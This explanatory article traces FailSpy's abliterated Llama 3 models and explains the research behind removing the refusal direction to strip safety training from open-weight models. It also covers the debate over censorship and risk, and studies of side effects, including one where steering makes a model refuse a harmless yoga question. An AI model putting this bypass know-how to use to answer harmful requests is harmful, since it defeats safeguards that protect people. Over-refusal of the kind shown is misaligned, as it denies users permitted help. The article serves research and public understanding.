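# FailSpy and the abliteration debate over the safety training of open-weight models

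## Who is FailSpy, and what did they release?

FailSpy is the pseudonym of a developer who in May 2024 published copies of Meta's Llama 3 language models, edited so that they rarely refuse requests. FailSpy called the copies "abliterated", and other people have since used the word for thousands of their own models. The public record of the project consists mostly of model cards, which are the pages describing each model on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models.

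FailSpy could make these edits because Llama 3 is an open-weight model, which means its developer, Meta, published its weights for anyone to download, run and alter. A language model's weights, also called parameters, are the billions of numbers that determine how it turns a piece of text into a reply. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their leading models on their own servers, so the public can only send requests to those models. Meta released Llama 3 on 18 April 2024 in two sizes, with about 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, hence the "8B" and "70B" in the names of FailSpy's versions.

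Training such a model takes two stages. In the first and far larger one, it learns to predict text. Llama 3 was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, in this stage, according to Meta's model card on Hugging Face. The resulting model contains a great deal of knowledge but does not reliably behave like an assistant. The second stage, fine-tuning, trains the model further on new examples, which for Llama 3 included over 10 million annotated by people. Part of fine-tuning is safety training, which teaches the model, among other things, to decline harmful requests. A reply that declines a request is called a refusal.

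Safety training can leave a model refusing too little or too much. Meta acknowledged in the Llama 3 model card that some risks would probably remain, and it also reported work to stop Llama 3 from refusing harmless requests as often as Llama 2 had. It offered developers Llama Guard, a separate program that filters a model's inputs and outputs, but the filter protects a service only if the operator chooses to run it, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave it out.

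Most other controls have the same weakness. A company that hosts a model can read requests, close an account or withdraw the model. Open-weight models run on the user's own computer and need no internet connection, so their developers cannot see what anyone asks, as Huo Jingnan of the US broadcaster NPR explained in WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). Developers also cannot recall them, because deleting the original download leaves every earlier copy in place. Contributors to CTC Sentinel (2026), a counterterrorism journal from West Point, judged that guardrails are "probably removable for all open-weight models", and that a release could therefore be catastrophic and irreversible.

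People were removing refusals well before FailSpy. *What does abliteration actually cost* traces the practice on Hugging Face to at least 2023, when Eric Hartford released Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, a model fine-tuned on examples that contained no refusals. In spring 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues posted an early account of research showing that refusal in many chat models depends on a single direction in the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes as it processes text. Editing the weights could remove that direction without further training. At least one other person acted on the post before FailSpy did. The account hjhj3168 released *Llama-3-8b-Orthogonalized-exl2*, a Llama 3 8B with a similar edit, whose entire description was "for research purposes only". A Hugging Face listing dates its last update to 1 May. FailSpy added a name for the technique, a steady run of models,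 and the code that produced them.

### The releases of May 2024

The earliest of them seems to be Kappa-3, an edited copy of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model. Featherless, a company that sells access to open-weight models, gives 6 May 2024 as the publication date in its listing *failspy/kappa-3-phi-abliterated* (2024). In the card for *kappa-3-phi-abliterated*, FailSpy wrote only one sentence about a Phi-3 "with reduced ability to 'refuse'" and a note on file formats. The model generated the rest, a boastful self-introduction that includes a claim that the edit lets it work more efficiently. The claim is wrong, because editing a model's weights this way doesn't change how much arithmetic it does, and the passage is best read as a joke.

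FailSpy's modified Llama 3 models followed a day later. FailSpy created the 8B model's card on 7 May, according to the edit history of failspy's *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated*, and Featherless' *failspy/llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024) gives the same date for the 70B model. The two cards have nearly the same text. In the *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated Model Card*, FailSpy credited the method to Arditi and colleagues' post and described the result as the original model with its strongest refusal direction "orthogonalized out", meaning that FailSpy had changed the weights so that the model could no longer write along that direction. FailSpy also published the code notebook used to make this model and Kappa-3.

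A second version of the 8B model came out on 9 May, according to Featherless' *QuixiAI/Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v2* (2024). It first appeared under Cognitive Computations, a group that publishes models on Hugging Face, but the file history of *Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v2* lists FailSpy as the only contributor. The *Model Card for Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v2* describes the model as "MUCH better" at answering without disclaimers and attributes the gain to using more data to locate the refusal direction, but gives no measurements. FailSpy never made a second version of the 70B model because they wanted to refine the method before using computing time on a model that might be no better.

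FailSpy introduced the refined method in the third versions of the 70B model, released on 19 May (Featherless' *failspy/Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*, 2024), and the 8B model, released on 20 May (Featherless' *failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*, 2024). The 70B model skipped version two. FailSpy was "quite pleased" with the method and thought it caused fewer hallucinations, meaning confident false statements. This too was an impression, and the card reports no test of it. FailSpy released an edited copy of a mid-sized Phi-3 on 22 May (Featherless' *failspy/Phi-3-medium-4k-instruct-abliterated-v3*, 2024) and version 3.5 of the 70B model on 28 May. Version 3.5 confined the edit to a smaller part of the network. It also fixed faults in the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into the fragments a model reads (Featherless' *failspy/Meta-Llama-3-70B-Instruct-abliterated-v3.5*,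 2024).

Amid these releases, FailSpy packaged the code as a library called abliterator, which other programmers could reuse. People who study the insides of language models could use it to find a feature such as refusal and remove it, without writing their own code for each model. Ecosyste.ms' *FailSpy/abliterator* (2024), an entry in a directory of open-source software, dates the repository to 21 May and the latest change to 28 May. The library had 19 stars, the equivalent of bookmarks, when Ecosyste.ms checked it the next day.

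FailSpy did little of this kind afterwards. According to Featherless' *failspy/Llama-3-8B-Instruct-MopeyMule* (2024), FailSpy released a Llama 3 on 30 May with weights edited to make it sound gloomy. Hugging Face shows a collection of 17 third-generation items that FailSpy last updated on 3 June. The one later release of note, from about June 2024, is *Nemotron-4-340B-Instruct-SafeTensors*, a conversion of a very large Nvidia model into a common file format, which FailSpy did not label abliterated. In June 2026, FailSpy's profile still listed the May 2024 models under the heading *Latest gen of the abliterated models I've produced*. As far as the public record shows, FailSpy released all of the abliterated models within about a month.

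### Stated motives and caveats

FailSpy explained the purpose most fully in the card for the third 8B version. Another account, Iambackup, keeps a complete copy of the card in *Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*. FailSpy called the model "uncensored in the purest form I can manage" and said that no other behaviour was new or changed. FailSpy thought the method's "most valuable aspect" was that it kept as much as possible of the original model's knowledge and training while removing one unwanted tendency, refusing users.

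FailSpy made up the word "abliterated" by combining "ablate", the research term for removing a feature from a model, with "obliterated". The name was meant to distinguish these models from "uncensored" fine-tunes like Hartford's. Fine-tuning on new examples can change a model's tone and knowledge along with its refusals. FailSpy considered ablation "much more surgical" and thought it needed far less data, but still recommended fine-tuning for broad changes in behaviour and suggested trying the two together.

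FailSpy devotes as much of the model card to curiosity about the technique as to any wish for an uncensored model. FailSpy thought similar edits could add or remove other specific behaviors that would otherwise require a long system prompt. The card describes removing refusal as "the most basic way to use ablation", and FailSpy ends it by offering to support anyone who tries another use.

FailSpy warned in card after card that the model might still refuse a request, misunderstand it, or lecture the user about ethics. In the first Llama 3 cards, FailSpy admitted to having "obviously" not tested the models extensively, warned of "interesting quirks", and asked users to report them so that everyone could learn about the side effects. FailSpy also wrote in these cards that the model is "in all other respects the same" as Meta's. FailSpy could not have known that without extensive testing, so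 the statement is better read as a description of what FailSpy was aiming for.

In the model cards, FailSpy treats refusal as an undesirable habit without arguing the point. FailSpy gives no view on catastrophic risk or regulation in the cards and appears to have made no public statement on either subject, so assigning FailSpy to one side of the political dispute over open-weight models is guesswork.

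### How the label spread

Maxime Labonne, who writes tutorials on language models, did much to spread the word "abliteration" early on. On 13 June 2024, Labonne published *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a guide on Hugging Face that adapted FailSpy's notebook and linked to FailSpy's library and models. It explained the method to people who would never have read the research. Labonne also did some of the testing that FailSpy's model cards lacked, though on a different Llama 3 derivative. The edited model scored lower than its source on every benchmark Labonne ran, so at least in this case the edit had affected more than refusals. Further training recovered most of the loss, except in mathematics.

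By September 2024, Featherless' *huihui-ai/Meta-Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-abliterated* (2024), a description of another developer's model, credited FailSpy with developing the technique, which FailSpy had always attributed to Arditi and colleagues. People also now use "abliteration" for a family of similar edits, some with extra fine-tuning, which blurs the distinction FailSpy coined the word to mark. By 2026 a company was trading under the name Abliteration, according to Gizmodo's *While AI industry frets over safeguards, one company is building a model*.

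Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models at the end of May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WYSU's story. Huo linked the recent growth to new tools that automate the edit. With custom fine-tunes and every repackaged copy included, the 2026 total is more than 15,000, from more than 3,600 authors.

The most careful independent survey is Sokhansanj's *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025), which covers uncensored models of every kind. Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for names and tags that suggest the removal of safety training and found 8,608 repositories, from 1,303 accounts, as of 9 September 2025. Together they had at least 43.1 million downloads. By comparison, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a single ordinary model small enough to run on a home computer, had 38.4 million.

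None of these figures is a count of users. Repositories are often copies, so one edited model can appear many times. More than half of the repositories in Sokhansanj's survey use a file format meant for consumer hardware, and one account, apparently run by a single person who converts models in bulk, hosts 1,593 of them. The survey also relied on labels to find models, and its keywords included "roleplay", which doesn't necessarily mean that anyone changed the safety training. Labels are a poor guide to behaviour. When Sokhansanj put unsafe requests to 20 of the modified models, they complied with 80% on average, compared with 19.2% for unmodified ones, so FailSpy's warning about leftover refusals applies to modified models generally.

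Downloads are a closer measure of use, but they can overstate it. Hugging Face does not publish figures per user, and someone who runs a model on rented machines may download it again each time. Downloads can also understate use, because someone can use one copy for years or share it with others untracked. They are very uneven, with five accounts supplying 60.6% of the downloads that Sokhansanj could track. In May 2026, the page for Kappa-3, the first model in FailSpy's series, showed 14 downloads in a month.

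Harm is even harder to measure, because it depends on what people do with the answers and whether they could have found the same information elsewhere, and the evidence for it is anecdotal. Huo's examples in WYSU's story include accounts on X that described making pornography with abliterated models, and a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI. The same story mentions legitimate uses, including cybersecurity research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Nobody has a figure for how common either kind of use is. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of uncensored models in cybercrime, begins by noting that such models are spreading but researchers have done little to find out how people build and use them.

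## How can removing one direction stop a model from refusing?

The method that FailSpy applied to Llama 3 comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model between a request and a reply. FailSpy worked from an April 2024 forum post, which Arditi, Obeso and colleagues later expanded into a study of 13 chat models. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) was published at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The researchers first looked for the individual components that produce a refusal. That search gave only a rough outline, so they tried describing refusal at a coarser level, as a single feature that many different harmful requests bring out.

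### Refusal as a direction

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes an activation, usually a list of thousands of numbers, for each fragment of the text. Just as two numbers can specify a point on a sheet of paper, these numbers specify a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Many researchers think models represent concepts such as sentiment or truth as directions in that space, so that moving a point along a direction strengthens the concept.

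To look for a refusal direction, Arditi and colleagues ran each model on harmful and harmless requests and averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful average gives the difference of means, r. Dividing r by its length gives r̂, a unit vector with the same direction. The averages differ from place to place in the model, so the method yields many candidates. The researchers kept the one that best controlled refusal on a separate set of requests while changing other behaviour least.

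Directional ablation removes the chosen direction from an activation x:

x' = x − r̂(r̂ᵀx)

The term r̂ᵀx is a single number, the distance that x extends along r̂. Multiplying r̂ by that number gives the part of x that lies along r̂, which the formula then subtracts.

In a two-dimensional example, suppose the activations for harmful requests average (4, 5) and those for harmless ones average (1, 1). Their difference r is (3, 4), which has length 5, so r̂ is (0.6, 0.8). A new request produces the activation (5, 2), whose component along r̂ is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 2 = 4.6. Subtracting 4.6 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (2.24, −1.68). The component along r̂ is now 0.6 × 2.24 − 0.8 × 1.68 = 0, so later layers receive nothing along the refusal direction.

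The edit leaves everything at right angles to r̂ unchanged. In two dimensions that is only half of the activation, but in a real model the edit removes one dimension out of thousands. This is the basic reason a model can lose its refusals and keep most of its other abilities.

Adding r to the harmless average, (1, 1), gives the harmful average, (4, 5). If the direction controls refusal, adding r to the model's activations for a harmless request should make the model refuse it.

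The permanent edit that FailSpy distributed, called weight orthogonalization, builds the same subtraction into the model's parameters.

### The evidence that the direction controls refusal

Arditi and colleagues tested removal and addition on all 13 models, which came from five families and had between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters. For removal, they gave each model 100 harmful requests and counted stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry" in the replies. Because a reply can avoid those phrases and still be useless, they also used Llama Guard 2, a version of Meta's filter, to classify each reply as safe or unsafe. The unedited models refused nearly all of the requests. Removing the direction sharply reduced refusals and made unsafe replies common.

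The researchers tested adding r on 100 harmless requests that the unedited models normally answered. With r added, the models refused them. Gemma 7B, a Google model, declined to list three benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

Either result alone would be weaker evidence. Damage to a model can stop it from refusing, and a hard enough push on its activations might cause refusals through a mechanism it doesn't normally use. An experiment on Qwen 1.8B, a small Alibaba model, suggests that models also use the direction when nobody edits their activations. The researchers took an adversarial suffix, a string of odd-looking text that gets a model to answer harmful requests, and added it to 128 of them. The suffix reduced activation along the refusal direction to about the level found with harmless requests, while random text of the same length left it high.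 The experiment tested only one suffix on one model.

Other researchers have since reproduced the finding that removing the direction reduces refusals. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), ablating the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20% and left refusals of harmless requests at zero.

Results varied much more on HarmBench, a standard test of attacks on safety training. Arditi and colleagues used 159 of its requests and measured the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a judge scored as answered rather than refused. The rate depended heavily on the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's first message.

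| Model | Unedited, default system prompt | Edited, default system prompt | Edited, no system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 13B | 0.5% | 6.9% | 61.0% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 84.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

Llama 2's default system prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests suggested that the wording alone does not explain the gap. The two families may respond differently to system prompts in general. The right-hand column matters more to people who run an open-weight model at home, because they can leave out the system prompt. The middle column matters scientifically because Llama-2 70B, with its system prompt in place, still resisted more than 95% of the requests after losing its refusal direction. It therefore probably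 had some other way to refuse.

The edit had little effect on scores in most tests of ability. Llama-3 70B scored 79.8 on MMLU, a broad exam of knowledge, compared with 79.9 before the edit, and 90.8 on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 91.2. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Scores on it fell consistently across the models, including from 61.8 to 59.5 for Llama-3 70B. Arditi and colleagues point out that TruthfulQA asks about conspiracies, stereotypes and misinformation, which are close to subjects that models refuse to discuss, so an edit aimed at refusal could plausibly change the answers.

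### What FailSpy took and what FailSpy added

FailSpy openly took the method from the forum post. According to Labonne's guide on Hugging Face, FailSpy also based the notebook on one by the original researchers.

FailSpy contributed the name, the library, and finished models that people could download without running any code. FailSpy also refined the method between versions, but without published measurements, nobody can tell how much the refinements improved the original method.

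FailSpy's version of abliteration did not include preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse replies. FailSpy had not "really gotten around to" combining the edit with fine-tuning, according to the card for the third 8B model, reproduced in Hugging Face's *Exllama v2 failspy/Meta-Llama-3-8B-Instruct-abliterated-v3*. Labonne added preference training later, as the repair step in the June 2024 guide. People often describe abliteration as ablation followed by preference training, and this confusion may have started because Labonne's edited model and the retrained one both had "abliterated" in their names.

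Arditi and colleagues also faced a dispute over credit. Andy Zou, lead author of *Representation Engineering* (2023), objected that his paper had already shown "exactly this". Zou's group had used a harmfulness direction to strengthen refusal, and their published code included a demonstration that reversed its sign to bypass refusal. They had also tried projection, the operation behind directional ablation, and found too little benefit to justify the complication. Arditi's group replied that the paper contained no result on bypassing refusal and that the demonstration covered one prompt on one model. In their own trials, ablation had reliably stopped refusals while keeping the model coherent, and subtracting the direction had not. They apologised for leaving out a section on related work and added one that cited Zou. Both sides had a point, because researchers already knew how to push refusal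 up or down with a direction, but Arditi's group showed that removing the direction worked consistently across many models with little damage.

### MopeyMule, a gloomy Llama

FailSpy also used the method to change a model's manner rather than its refusals. Llama-3-8B-Instruct-MopeyMule, a version of Llama 3 from late May 2024, is gloomy, listless and unhelpful because FailSpy added a direction. To find that direction, FailSpy ran the model on the same harmless requests twice, once normally and once with a system prompt that asked for grumpy, irritable replies, and compared the activations. Changing a model's behaviour by adding or removing a direction in its activations is called steering.

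People had been asking FailSpy whether the technique could remove a chat model's built-in cheerfulness, and whether it could work in reverse. In the model's card on Hugging Face, FailSpy presented MopeyMule as an answer to both questions, and as proof that the method could find a feature other than refusal. FailSpy compared the edit to "introducing a 'prompt' into the model's weights directly". The edited model always behaves roughly as the original did under the grumpy system prompt, without being given that prompt. By the same comparison, removing a direction would work like a negative prompt, steering the model away from what the prompt asks for.

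The comparison is a helpful picture of the method, but it isn't exact. A prompt can set conditions that a fixed change to the weights doesn't have, such as being gloomy only about the weather. The prompt's effect can also depend on the rest of the conversation.

The evidence is a few sample exchanges. In reply to a request for ideas for a niece's birthday party, the model produced a sigh, a suggestion of balloons, and a question about what the point was. The change of tone is obvious, but FailSpy did not count how often it appeared, compare the edit with using the system prompt, or test what else had changed. The benchmark scores on the model card are Meta's, for the unedited Llama 3. When MopeyMule answered that it didn't know how the Moon got there, that could have been part of the bored tone or a sign that it had lost the ability to answer, and only a test of its knowledge could separate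 the two. One success also doesn't show how many other traits someone could add this way, or how many attempts would fail. FailSpy did not oversell the model, and wrote that it was "just meant to show off behavioural changes".

### One direction or several?

FailSpy's first Llama 3 model card describes removing the "strongest refusal direction", wording that allows for the possibility of weaker ones. Arditi and colleagues called their paper an existence proof and warned that the direction they found might represent "harm" or "danger" instead of refusal itself.

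In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues found one direction for harmfulness and another for refusal. Steering a model along the harmfulness direction could make it interpret a harmless request as harmful. Steering it along the refusal direction tended to produce a refusal without reversing its judgment of the request. A model could even register a request as harmless and still refuse it. The two signals also appear at different points in the text. In *HARC* (2026), a later paper on defences, researchers read harmfulness at the end of the user's request and refusal just after it, before the reply begins.

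This separation may explain why the two groups in the credit dispute reported different effects from adversarial suffixes. Zou's group found that its harmfulness direction barely changed when suffixes were added, while Arditi's group found that a suffix strongly suppressed the refusal direction. Both findings can be right if a suffix stops the model from refusing but not from recognising harm. Abliteration could work the same way, which would fit FailSpy's warning that an edited model may still lecture the user about ethics.

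Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) challenged the word "single" more directly in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They searched for directions by optimisation instead of averaging activations, and each direction had to meet two conditions. Adding more of it had to make refusal steadily more likely, and removing it had to make the model answer harmful requests without changing its replies to harmless ones. They found regions of such directions, which they call concept cones. A cone contains every combination of a few basic directions with no negative weights. They found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested, although more of the directions in a cone worked poorly as the number of dimensions grew.

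The basic directions of a cone may not be separate mechanisms, even though they are at right angles to one another. When Wollschläger and colleagues removed one direction, a second at right angles to it also became weaker in later layers, because each layer mixes the output of the one before. They therefore searched for directions that did not affect one another anywhere in the model, and found several. Most of these were weaker individually, but their effects added up. In Gemma 2 2B, removing four or more together stopped more refusals than removing the difference-of-means direction. This is good evidence for more than one mechanism, although the researchers optimised every direction towards the same target replies, which they had generated using the difference-of-means direction.

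*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) helps explain why removing one direction works so well. The researchers computed separate directions for 11 sets of requests, including harmful ones, ones too vague to answer, ones beyond the model's abilities, and harmless ones that models wrongly refuse. The directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (identical directions score 1, and directions at right angles score 0). Yet adding almost any of them had the same effect, raising refusals of harmful and harmless requests together. In Gemma 2 9B, each of the 11 raised both rates above 90%. The main exception was the direction for incomplete requests, which had practically no effect in Qwen 7B.

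The style of the refusal varied with the direction. A direction derived from requests that treat the model as a person produced refusals about not being human, and one derived from incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion. Joad and colleagues then broke the activations down into smaller recurring features. They found a core that many kinds of refusal share, plus a long tail of features specific to a style or subject.

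A hypothetical example shows how a shared core can produce this pattern. Suppose three numbers describe each direction, the first for the core and the other two for the styles of two kinds of refusal. The two directions are then (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1), and their cosine similarity is 0.5.

- Adding either direction raises the first number, so either one causes refusal, in its own style.
- Removing the first direction from the second leaves (0.5, −0.5, 1). Half of the core survives, and perhaps some refusals with it.
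- Removing their average, (1, 0.5, 0.5), takes the first number to zero in both.

An average over many kinds of refusal can therefore capture the shared part better than a direction taken from any one kind. Joad and colleagues saw this in their removal tests. A direction computed from a mixture of all 11 sets reversed 87.1% of refusals in Qwen 7B, 69.5% in Llama 3 8B and 81.1% in Gemma 2 9B. The direction from general safety requests alone reversed 12.5%, 14.1% and 1.8% in the same models. These lower figures are surprising, and hard to reconcile with their statement that removing the safety direction made safety refusals collapse. The result for the mixed direction is firmer, though it comes from only three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters.

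Wang and Miehling (2026) make a similar distinction in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*. They asked how many directions are needed to control refusal reliably. For refusals that come from safety training, one direction was enough, and several different ones worked about equally well. For refusals in general contexts, even five did not capture the full range of behaviour. The word "single" therefore accurately describes how many directions it takes to control safety refusals, which is all that abliteration needs, but not how models represent refusal as a whole.

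## What do abliterated models show about safety training?

A single edit can remove most of a model's refusals. Some people see this as confirmation that refusals are company policy and that users are better off without them. Others take it as a warning that safety training changes little inside a model, and conclude that nobody should rely on it when deciding whether to publish weights.

### Censorship or safety?

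A commenter on Arditi and colleagues' forum post argued that refusal is undesirable, which FailSpy never did. The commenter thought that a model that does what its user asks isn't misaligned, or is at most misaligned with its developer's policies, and was disappointed that researchers who worry about human extinction had accepted the companies' description of refusal as "safety". Research on refusal might still matter to those researchers as a test of whether developers can make a model follow any rule that its user wants it to break.

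Neel Nanda, who supervised the research, agreed with much of this. He described the work as interpretability research first, thought many refusals were silly, and didn't care whether GPT-4 used rude words. He also saw little connection between refusals and the danger of a model that deceives its developers. But he expected models to become able to help terrorists make better biological weapons, though he didn't think they could at the time. He wanted companies that offered such models as a hosted service to make them as hard to jailbreak as possible. That is a good argument for refusals on hosted models but a much weaker one for refusals on Llama 3, because anyone who wants to misuse an open-weight model can also edit it.

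Other readers asked who counts as the user. A model that browses the web will read pages by strangers, some of which may contain instructions to hand over private data, and a model that obeys them isn't serving the person who runs it. A powerful system also needs to refuse orders from people who lack the authority to give them. These are good reasons to want a model that can refuse, but they concern whose instructions it should follow, while the commenter objected to rules about which subjects are off limits. Abliteration may not remove refusals based on who gives the instructions, given Wang and Miehling's result on refusals outside safety training.

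Part of the dispute arises because companies' models may give much the same reason for refusing to write erotica as for refusing to help start an epidemic. Critics argue that calling both refusals "safety" discredits the word. The usual abliteration edit doesn't distinguish between them either. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* (2026) reports that public uncensored versions of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, refuse only 0–20% of harmful requests in every domain tested. An edit aimed at one domain left substantial refusals in the others, so someone who objects only to refusals of, say, security questions could in principle remove those and keep the rest.

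### Did publishing the method add risk?

The researchers acknowledged in *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* that their method was simpler and cheaper than earlier ones, but they did not think it introduced new risk. Other researchers had already shown that fine-tuning on malicious examples could cheaply undo safety training, and the developers of all the chat models in the study had also published the base models, the versions from before safety training. The base models only partly support this view, because a base model is a poor substitute for an edited chat model that still follows instructions.

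In the comments on the post, one researcher doubted that anyone who compared all the available methods would choose this one over careful fine-tuning. One of the post's authors stressed that it was easy and took only minutes on a model with 70 billion parameters. Young (2026) writes in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* that the method requires one graphics processor and a few hundred prompts.

Nanda reconsidered in a later comment on the post, when Hugging Face had about 5,000 models with "abliterated" in their names. He had assumed that anyone who really wanted an unrestricted model would fine-tune one, and that with open models "you only need one person who actually cares" for others to use the result. "I was wrong on that one," he wrote, because there turned out to be real demand. He guessed that people liked the edit because it was easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, and because others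 had made good libraries and tutorials. FailSpy's library and Labonne's guide fit that description, though Nanda named neither.

He still thinks jailbroken open models would have been available without the paper. He had hoped it would make people more aware of how fragile the safeguards on open models are, and thought it probably had, but he didn't know whether that had changed anything. He thought the paper had a larger effect on research. It had more than 400 citations and had inspired at least some work in every frontier lab.

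Nanda is judging his own paper, but he is probably right about the availability of uncensored models, since Hartford's uncensored fine-tune came out the year before. But a method that hobbyists can run also affects how soon an unrestricted version of each new model appears and how many models get one. The account hjhj3168 posted an edited Llama 3 on Hugging Face within two weeks of Meta's release. It is hard to say how much of the later growth in unrestricted models would have happened anyway.

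### Willingness and ability

Many people conclude from abliterated models that safety training is shallow. Whether they are right depends on which effect of the training they mean. Safety training could change whether a model is willing to answer, whether it is able to do the task, or what values its answers express. Abliteration targets only willingness, so it helps separate that effect from the other two.

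The evidence on willingness is strong, with some support from research on how training changes a model. Young cites work in which preference training taught a model to bypass its ability to produce toxic text but did not remove that ability. Edited models still don't answer everything. *Not All Refusals Are Equal* found that they mainly complied with requests similar to those the researchers had used to find the refusal direction.

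To separate willingness from ability, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) used a task with checkable results in *Willing but Unable*. They asked three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder, an Alibaba programming model, to rewrite 70 safe pieces of code (20 longer web applications and 50 short snippets) so that each contained a common database security flaw. Their purpose was defensive, since programs that detect such flaws need labelled examples to learn from. Each model completed the set three times before the edit and three times after. Automatic detectors checked the code, and two of the researchers reviewed everything the detectors flagged.

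| Model and type of code | Refused before edit | Succeeded before edit | Succeeded after edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, web applications | 0.0% | 31.7% | 25.0% |
| 3B, short snippets | 6.7% | 50.0% | 48.0% |
| 7B, web applications | 73.3% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| 7B, short snippets | 4.7% | 94.0% | 89.3% |
| 14B, web applications | 100.0% | 0.0% | 88.3% |
| 14B, short snippets | 100.0% | 0.0% | 96.7% |

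After the edit, refusals were at or near zero in every row. The 14B model had looked incapable because it refused everything, but it now succeeded about nine times in ten. The 3B model had hardly refused before the edit and gained nothing from it. When it failed, it often copied the safe code and added a comment, or changed the wrong part of the function. The edit let the larger models use an ability they already had, but didn't give the smallest model that ability. The 7B model's results on web applications fit this explanation. Before the edit, it succeeded on about 81% of the samples it didn't refuse, close to the 90% it reached afterwards.

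Safety training was also uneven before anyone modified the models. The 7B model refused nearly three quarters of the requests about web applications and hardly any about short snippets, although the instruction was the same.

The study covers one model family and one kind of flaw. It is weaker evidence that the edit does no damage, because the procedure rejected any edited model whose output failed a quality check. Someone who downloads an abliterated model from a stranger can't be sure it passed a similar check. Young notes that models edited with different tools differ greatly in ability, and in one comparison the largest drop on school mathematics problems was 18.8 percentage points.

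A model that answers more requests doesn't necessarily do more useful work. In *Ablating Safety*, Isaac and Gervais (2026) tested three small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters, on 30 authorised security tasks such as repairing flawed code. Suppressing the refusal direction raised the models' average score from 0.46 to 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. On ten requests for misuse, unsafe compliance rose from 0.10 to 0.47, or from about 3 to 14 of the 30 answers across the three models.

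The increase in unsafe answers is probably real, since the rate was similarly high when Isaac and Gervais repeated the test on one of the models. The gain in security score is too small to mean much. The original models had refused only 17% of the security tasks, so refusals weren't the main limit on their scores. Suppressing a random direction gave a score of 0.47, and in a smaller pilot, suppressing the refusal direction lowered the scores of all three Qwen models. Isaac and Gervais suppressed the refusal direction at runtime rather than editing the weights, so a permanently edited model might score differently.

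Fine-tuning on 240 examples of authorised security work improved ability much more, raising the same models' average score to 0.87, with unsafe compliance at 0.13. Some of that gain may have come from practising the kind of answer the scoring rules rewarded. On four repair tasks where the researchers could run the resulting code, the pass rate rose only from a quarter to a half.

### Does anything else change?

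*Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) tested FailSpy's claim that abliteration changes only refusal. Google's Gemma 4 26B, Alibaba's Qwen3 30B and an abliterated copy of each used the same briefings to predict whether each of 60 Warsaw stocks would rise or fall. They made 21,600 predictions over 18 weeks. The original models never refused the task, so abliteration had no refusals to remove.

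The abliterated copies predicted a market rise more often than the originals, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen. They showed no more skill, and Gemma's copy did better in weeks when the market rose and worse when it fell. Both copies used fewer words of doubt when criticising their own predictions, but their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell by 0.008 for Gemma and rose by 0.109 for Qwen, a pattern that a general loss of inhibition would not explain.

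The shift towards optimism is the best supported of these results, because Fafuła registered the hypothesis in advance and both models showed the shift. The result on words of doubt is more tentative, since Fafuła did not fix the word list before the run. The study covered only two pairs of models, and both abliterated copies came from one publisher. It also did not test an edit of similar size in a random direction, so the optimism could come from losing the refusal direction in particular or from any disturbance of the weights. Either way, someone who uses an abliterated model to make decisions would be relying on a more optimistic model.

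Fafuła also had to discard a first run of the Gemma copy because the copy came with an outdated template that garbled the prompt. A downloaded copy can therefore differ from the original in more than its weights.

Political views are a harder test of whether abliteration changes a model's values. In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026), Ko, a member of Taiwan's parliament, compared two models with their abliterated copies on 22 pairs of opposing statements, mostly about Taiwan's status, and a few about the Tiananmen killings of 1989. Each model judged the statements in English, in the Traditional characters used in Taiwan, and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China. A score of +1 means the model always took Taiwan's side, as Ko defined it from the constitution, and −1 means it always took Beijing's.

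Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Bolt scored +0.58 in Traditional characters and +0.05 in Simplified ones, and abliteration moved its scores by at most 0.06. Abliteration had more effect on Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, removing every refusal about 1989 and moving its scores 0.21 to 0.34 towards Taiwan's side. The edited model still agreed in all three versions that Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. A four-sentence system prompt then raised its scores to at least +0.93.

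Ko has a political stake in the question, and both models ran in heavily compressed form. The copies also came from two different variants of the edit, which could account for some of the difference between them. But these problems don't explain why changing only the characters changed the Nvidia model's answers about Taiwan so much, while its answers to control statements about other countries showed no such gap.

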